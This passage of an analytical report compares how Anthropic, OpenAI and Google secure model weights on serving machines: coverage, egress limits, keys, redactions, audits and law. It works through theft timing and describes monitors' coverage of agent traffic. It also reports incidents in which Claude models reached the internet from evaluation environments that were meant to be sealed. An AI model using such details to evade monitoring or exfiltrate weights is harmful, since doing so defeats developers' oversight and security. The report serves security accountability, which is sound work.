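- *The time the developer needs to detect a theft and block it*, preferably measured in a realistic test.
- *The exceptions*, including management networks and other connections without a limit, and the number of people who can raise the limit.

Anthropic has published only one figure for its bandwidth limits, an approximate size of "multi-terabyte", in its February 2026 report. With the other figures, a customer could compare the time a theft would take with the time Anthropic needs to stop it. In the example with 10,000 machines, a thief who controlled 100 of them and rounded the weights to 4 bits would finish in 30 hours, before a security team that took two days to react could stop the theft.

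## What the descriptions leave unstated, and what outsiders can check

Anthropic's limits on outgoing data are hard to judge because most of the figures behind them are missing, and other controls have similar gaps. A developer can describe a control truthfully even if it covers only some machines, or if someone can switch it off from another system. Eight facts would settle most of these doubts for a model in service:

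1. *The share of serving machines covered.* A thief needs only one copy, so a control on 95 percent of the machines leaves the other 5 percent to attack.
2. *The types of accelerator.* Chips differ in their support for TEEs, so a model that runs on three types of chip may have three levels of protection.
3. *The links between accelerators.* If the developer sends unencrypted weights over these links, someone who taps one could read them even if every chip is well protected.
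4. *The software that schedules and configures machines.* This software decides which program starts on which machine. Someone who controls it may be able to start a malicious program on a weight-holding node, or move the model to a less protected one.
5. *Copies served by outside clouds.* Readers need to know which providers hold the weights and who runs the serving software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish renting machines from a provider and building a service on them from using a provider's own inference service, such as Amazon Bedrock. In the second case, the provider's staff may control the scheduling software too.
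6. *The location of the keys*, including who can change the policy that releases them.
7. *The egress rate* at every connection between the weights and the internet.
8. *The time to detection*, including the time needed to block a theft.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups may leave a model's weights unprotected, however well the serving machines are built.

### What each developer has stated

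The table rates the documents discussed so far. "Partly stated" includes facts that a developer gives only for research machines or for a system that protects users' data.

| Fact | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of serving machines covered | Partly stated: one framework for every deployed model | Partly stated: ASL-3 applies to certain models, including at partners | Silent |
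| Types of accelerator | Silent: GPUs in general | Stated | Partly stated: TPUs, for users' data |
| Links between accelerators | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Scheduling and configuration software | Partly stated: research machines | Partly stated: reviews of infrastructure changes | Partly stated: for users' data |
| Copies served by outside clouds | Partly stated: OpenAI approves all access | Partly stated: names the clouds and requires equivalent controls | Silent |
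| Location of the keys to the weights | Silent | Silent | Partly stated: keys for users' data only |
| Egress rate | Silent | Partly stated: a limit exists | Silent |
| Time to detection | Silent: details of detection withheld | Silent | Silent |

Only one of the 24 entries is "stated", and it comes from a company statement about how Anthropic serves Claude, not from a security description. That statement doesn't show which models run on which chips.

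Anthropic gives more partial answers than the others, and some are quite informative. Its February 2026 inventory of models listed where customers could use each one. Older models, some of which also require ASL-3 protections, were available through the same three outside clouds as the newest ones. A customer can conclude that releasing newer models doesn't remove the older models' weights from other companies' machines. The inventory doesn't give the number of copies or explain how Anthropic and the cloud providers divide the work of running them.

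None of the ten controls in the same report deals directly with physical attacks, although these are one of the six categories into which Anthropic sorts attacks on its weights. The other five are compromised employee devices, supply chain attacks, compromised cloud infrastructure, attackers who gain higher privileges, and the removal of data. Anthropic calls the ten controls "notable", so it may well have others.

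The clearest gap is that none of the three developers describes how it protects the links between accelerators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude these links from their design. A customer who reads that a model runs in a TEE should therefore ask whether the protection covers one chip or all the chips that run the model.

#### A rough clue about detection

No developer has published how quickly it would detect a theft of weights, but an incident at Anthropic gives a rough idea of how a delay can arise. In April 2026, contractors obtained a key to Anthropic's models and had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. According to rud.is, Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, so nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew.

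If a theft of weights went unnoticed for two weeks, a thief limited to 10 megabits per second could send out about 1.5 terabytes, three times the size of the 4-bit copy in the earlier example. The comparison with the contractors' case is loose, because their access ran through a vendor's system and Anthropic presumably monitors the machines that hold its weights more closely. Even so, a company's reaction time after an alarm may be a poor guide to the total time a thief has.

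### Silence and redaction

A control's absence from a published description is only weak evidence that the control doesn't exist. Anthropic's non-binding plans for ASL-3 security, published in October 2024, included honeypots (traps for intruders) containing fake model weights and searches of its premises for hidden surveillance equipment. Neither measure is among the ten controls in the February 2026 report. Anthropic may have abandoned them, or it may use them and have left them off a selective list.

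A developer that says it is withholding details tells readers more than one that omits them without comment. When OpenAI said it was keeping details of its detection systems secret, it at least confirmed that it had such systems on its research machines.

Marked redactions can also show where the missing text belongs. The redaction in the February 2026 list is in the rule on approval by a second employee, so a customer can ask about that control. Anthropic cited "public safety considerations" both for this redaction and for removing an entire appendix. It removed the appendix's title too, so outsiders can't tell whether the appendix concerned the security of weights.

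The August report is harder to use because Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six. A caveat normally limits a claim, so the public version probably makes these controls look stronger than the full version does. If a customer relies on two of the controls, such as approval by a second person and limits on outgoing data, the chance that at least one has a hidden caveat is about 87 percent, assuming every combination of six controls is equally likely. For three controls, it is about 97 percent.

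Anthropic may have made these redactions because its security became worse between February and August, because it tested its controls more thoroughly, or because it described their limits more honestly. A customer can't tell which without seeing the text or hearing from someone who has.

#### Who can see the missing text

Outside reviewers can check whether a company redacts too much. For its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) gave all the redacted text to METR and to an internal team that tested the report's arguments, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. It had removed text that could increase the risk of misuse, and commercially sensitive text whose publication would not benefit the public enough. The second reason deserves more suspicion, since a company has an interest in defining commercial sensitivity broadly.

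Anthropic also redacts parts of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, its public list of safety goals. It says it wants to protect its intellectual property and avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. It shares the full version with its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and all full-time employees.

### Which figures could be public

Some of the missing facts would help a thief. Someone who knew both the egress limit and the usual time to detection could work out how much they could steal before anyone noticed. The name and version of the scheduling software would show which flaws to look for. The kind of criminals ASL-3 is meant to stop might gain the most, because they have less time and money to find these details themselves.

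Another reason for secrecy is that a future AI model might learn from published details how to avoid monitoring. According to rud.is, Anthropic left known weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents out of the public August report to keep them out of search indexes and training data.

Secrecy is less useful against a stronger attacker. An intelligence service that wanted to read the full Roadmap would need access to only one employee's copy. Cryptographers have long designed systems assuming that the attacker knows everything about them except the keys, and developers could make the same assumption when testing many of their controls.

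A KMS that releases keys only to attested machines should work even if a thief knows about it, and so should encryption on the links between accelerators. But a thief who knows what triggers an alarm can try to stay below the threshold, so developers have a much better reason to hide alarm settings than to hide whether they encrypt a link.

A developer could publish several facts at little risk:

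- The types of accelerator that run each model, and whether each type uses a TEE.
- The share of serving machines under each main control, rounded to a range such as "over 99 percent".
- Whether it encrypts the links between accelerators.
- Whether the cloud provider, the developer or a program inside the TEE holds the keys.
- The number of people who can change the key policy, also as a range.

If a developer published a low coverage figure, thieves would learn that a weak point exists but not where it is. The figure would also embarrass the developer, which may be a stronger reason than security to withhold it.

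The egress rate and the time to detection are more sensitive, but a developer could publish how they compare. It might report that, in a realistic test, its security team blocked a simulated theft in less than a tenth of the time needed to send out the smallest useful copy. Customers would then learn whether the two controls work together, especially if an outside team ran the test, and neither number would be revealed to a thief.

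Anthropic already publishes some figures that are at least as revealing. In August, it disclosed how much of its internal AI traffic its monitors examine. According to rud.is, one monitor covered 25 percent of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of other internal traffic in which models use tools. In October, Anthropic reported that in tests of the classifiers that block requests about biological weapons, its automated attack system matched or beat the best human attacker in all 24 comparisons.

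These figures concern misuse and misbehaving models, and may not help someone trying to steal weights. They still show that Anthropic can report coverage and test results without describing every weakness. Anthropic has reported no comparable result for an attempt to steal weights from a serving machine.

### What certificates and outside reviews establish

Certificates are usually the first outside evidence a customer receives. Anthropic wrote in its February report that it had tried to "broadly align" its security program for weights with three frameworks. A company can do this without an outside auditor, but certification involves one. Anthropic separately reports that it has obtained certification under one of the three, ISO 42001.

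| Framework | What an auditor examines | What it leaves open about served weights |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Whether the controls a company describes worked over a period of time | Whether they would stop a particular attacker, and whether the audit included weight-holding nodes |
| ISO 27001 | Whether a company manages information security risks systematically, within a stated scope | How strict each control is |
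| ISO 42001 | Whether a company has a system for governing its AI work | Most details of how it prevents theft |

These certificates show that an outside auditor has checked for orderly processes. That has some value, since many break-ins begin with neglected accounts and unpatched software. But none of the frameworks sets a maximum egress rate, requires attested key release or specifically covers the links between accelerators. A developer could pass all three audits and still have no answer to several of the eight questions.

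A SOC 2 report is more useful than the badge on a company's website because it describes the system the auditor examined. Companies usually give the report to customers under a confidentiality agreement. Customers can then check whether the system includes the machines that serve the model, and whether the auditor excluded controls operated by a cloud provider, as the rules allow. If those controls were excluded, customers also need the cloud provider's report.

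#### Penetration tests

Google DeepMind says in its 2026 framework that Google's infrastructure undergoes penetration testing. That is good practice, but the statement doesn't show how hard Gemini's weights would be to steal. Testing a public website for a week, for example, wouldn't show whether someone with employee credentials and months to try could reach a serving machine.

A useful summary of a security test would name the target, the access the testers started with, the time they had and how far they got. It could leave out the flaws they used. OpenAI describes outside testing of its research machines, but it didn't publish the results either.

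#### Reviews of named systems

NCC Group's review of Amazon's Nitro System is stronger evidence because it examined a specific claim about a specific system. The review came up in the dispute over cloud providers' staff, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic also cite it.

For Claude, the review can support only the claim about operators' access, and only for the copies on Amazon's machines. It doesn't show what happens on Google's or Microsoft's machines, or whether Anthropic's own administrators can read the weights. NCC Group's review of Private AI Compute is similarly limited because that system is designed to protect users' data.

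Reviewers with access to confidential material can also challenge a company's conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) used non-public information to assess one part of Anthropic's February report, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. This is a good sign for the independence of such reviews. However, METR was reviewing an argument about what AI research could lead to, not the controls on weights.

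The April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. A customer would learn more from a review of the August report that covered the six hidden caveats than from another general certificate.

### What the law makes developers disclose

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights". Developers can meet this requirement with a fairly general description, because the law doesn't require them to publish an egress rate or a list of protected machines.

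SB 53 also lets developers redact text to protect cybersecurity, trade secrets, public safety or national security. They have to describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Anthropic says its Risk Reports may meet some regulatory requirements but that it handles others in separate documents, so the reports alone don't contain all its legal disclosures.

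As enacted, SB 53 treats the theft of a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. If a theft has caused neither, the developer might not have to report it under that provision, even though the thief could use the model for years.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies can voluntarily use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter asks signatories to state which attackers their security should stop, and to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights. But the detailed documents go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may get only a summary, so a regulator may be able to fill in much more of the checklist than a customer can.

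Technical standards for AI data centers are still at an early stage. A customer can use the zones in NIST's July 2026 draft by Guo and Tomlinson to ask where a control applies, such as whether a limit covers the management zone as well as the public gateway. The document is a draft analysis, so the customer can't yet treat it as certification that a developer has answered those questions well.

### When the configuration differs from the description

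Several 2026 incidents show why a description needs testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from or through outside evaluation environments, which Anthropic attributed to a misconfiguration. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports four affected evaluations, all built by one partner. The models had been told that they had no internet access, so the description did not match the configuration. However, these were test environments, and the incidents are not evidence about the machines that serve customers.

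Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on the test environments being configured correctly. It now asks outside testers to verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to let the model try to escape under close supervision. Developers could check serving machines similarly by regularly trying to send data from a node that holds model weights to an unapproved address. RAND recommends such tests at SL4.

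Misconfigured controls can also go unnoticed outside security tests. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous biological requests blocked no traffic from the vendors that supply human feedback on its models. According to rud.is, this affected roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

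Those classifiers don't protect weights from theft. But if anyone had asked Anthropic in 2025 whether they were in use, it would probably have sincerely said yes. Measuring their coverage could have revealed the gap much sooner, provided the measurement didn't depend on the same faulty setting.

In its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged errors in its security processes and in training, monitoring and evaluation. It didn't think the errors posed a significant safety risk with that model, but wrote that the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for much more capable ones. Such admissions make its reports more credible, but customers can't tell from this report whether any of the errors affected the machines that hold weights.

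In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) wrote that Anthropic had not fully answered its questions about the evaluation incidents, including which internal systems a compromised model could reach. That question also matters for weight security, because an attacker who took over the model's machine might be able to use the same connections. A letter can put pressure on a company, but it doesn't let outsiders inspect the company's systems.

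### Security goals that could fill the gaps

Anthropic's Roadmap is the most useful public guide to what may change, because it gives dates and records delays. The table shows the goals most relevant to security, as of October 19, 2026.

| Goal | Target date | Progress | Gap it could help fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Leveling up across the board": a strong majority of a list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Under way; Anthropic added data center physical security and platform security in October | Coverage and the software that runs machines |
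| "Eyes on everything": central records of important AI development work, with AI searching them for threats | January 1, 2027 | Under way | Time to detection, mainly inside the company |
| Fully automated attack investigations | January 1, 2027 | Under way | Little, since it concerns misuse of the service |
| Prototype of a highly secure working environment | September 30, 2026 | "Broadly achieved", according to Anthropic | Egress and network isolation |
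| Prototype of inference verification | September 30, 2026 | Achieved, according to Anthropic | Tampering with a model in service |

The additions to the first goal are important because Anthropic is building its own data centers and running more models on "bare-metal" machines, which normally means servers without a cloud provider's virtualization layer. These changes could reduce the number of cloud provider staff who might reach the weights, but they would also make Anthropic more responsible for the building, the firmware and the scheduling software.

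Inference verification is unusual because Anthropic clearly connects it with serving. Anthropic's prototype runs on production inference and checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, mainly to stop an attacker from secretly modifying or replacing the model. While developing the prototype, Anthropic began signing all internal token traffic, which revealed one rare and harmless error.

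The technique might also help detect theft of the model's weights. A thief who hid pieces of the weights in replies would be sending text that the model hadn't produced, and checking the outputs could expose the mismatch. Anthropic hasn't claimed this benefit, which would depend on how many replies the system checked and whether the thief could interfere with the check.

None of the current goals in the table would directly show where Anthropic keeps the keys to its weights. In February, Anthropic listed a possible study of confidential computing for the whole model development process. It also considered a pilot in which even its researchers would use models only through APIs, without handling the raw weights. It chose the secure environment and inference verification instead, though it may be working on the other ideas outside the Roadmap.

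Anthropic thinks its AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have achieved most of its goals by then. But its broadest security goal isn't due until July 2027. Anthropic gave this goal priority in May, but the due date is the same as in that month's version. If the forecast is right, some of the security improvements may arrive after the models that need them most.

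Anthropic itself decides whether it has met these goals, and GovAI points out that they aren't hard commitments. Even so, a customer can return to the Roadmap in January and July 2027 and ask what was finished. OpenAI and Google give no comparable set of dated goals in the documents discussed here. The closest equivalents are OpenAI's undated search for an engineer to help deploy TEEs, Google's plan to let outside experts check the attestations in Private AI Compute, and Google Cloud's planned TPU 8tx.
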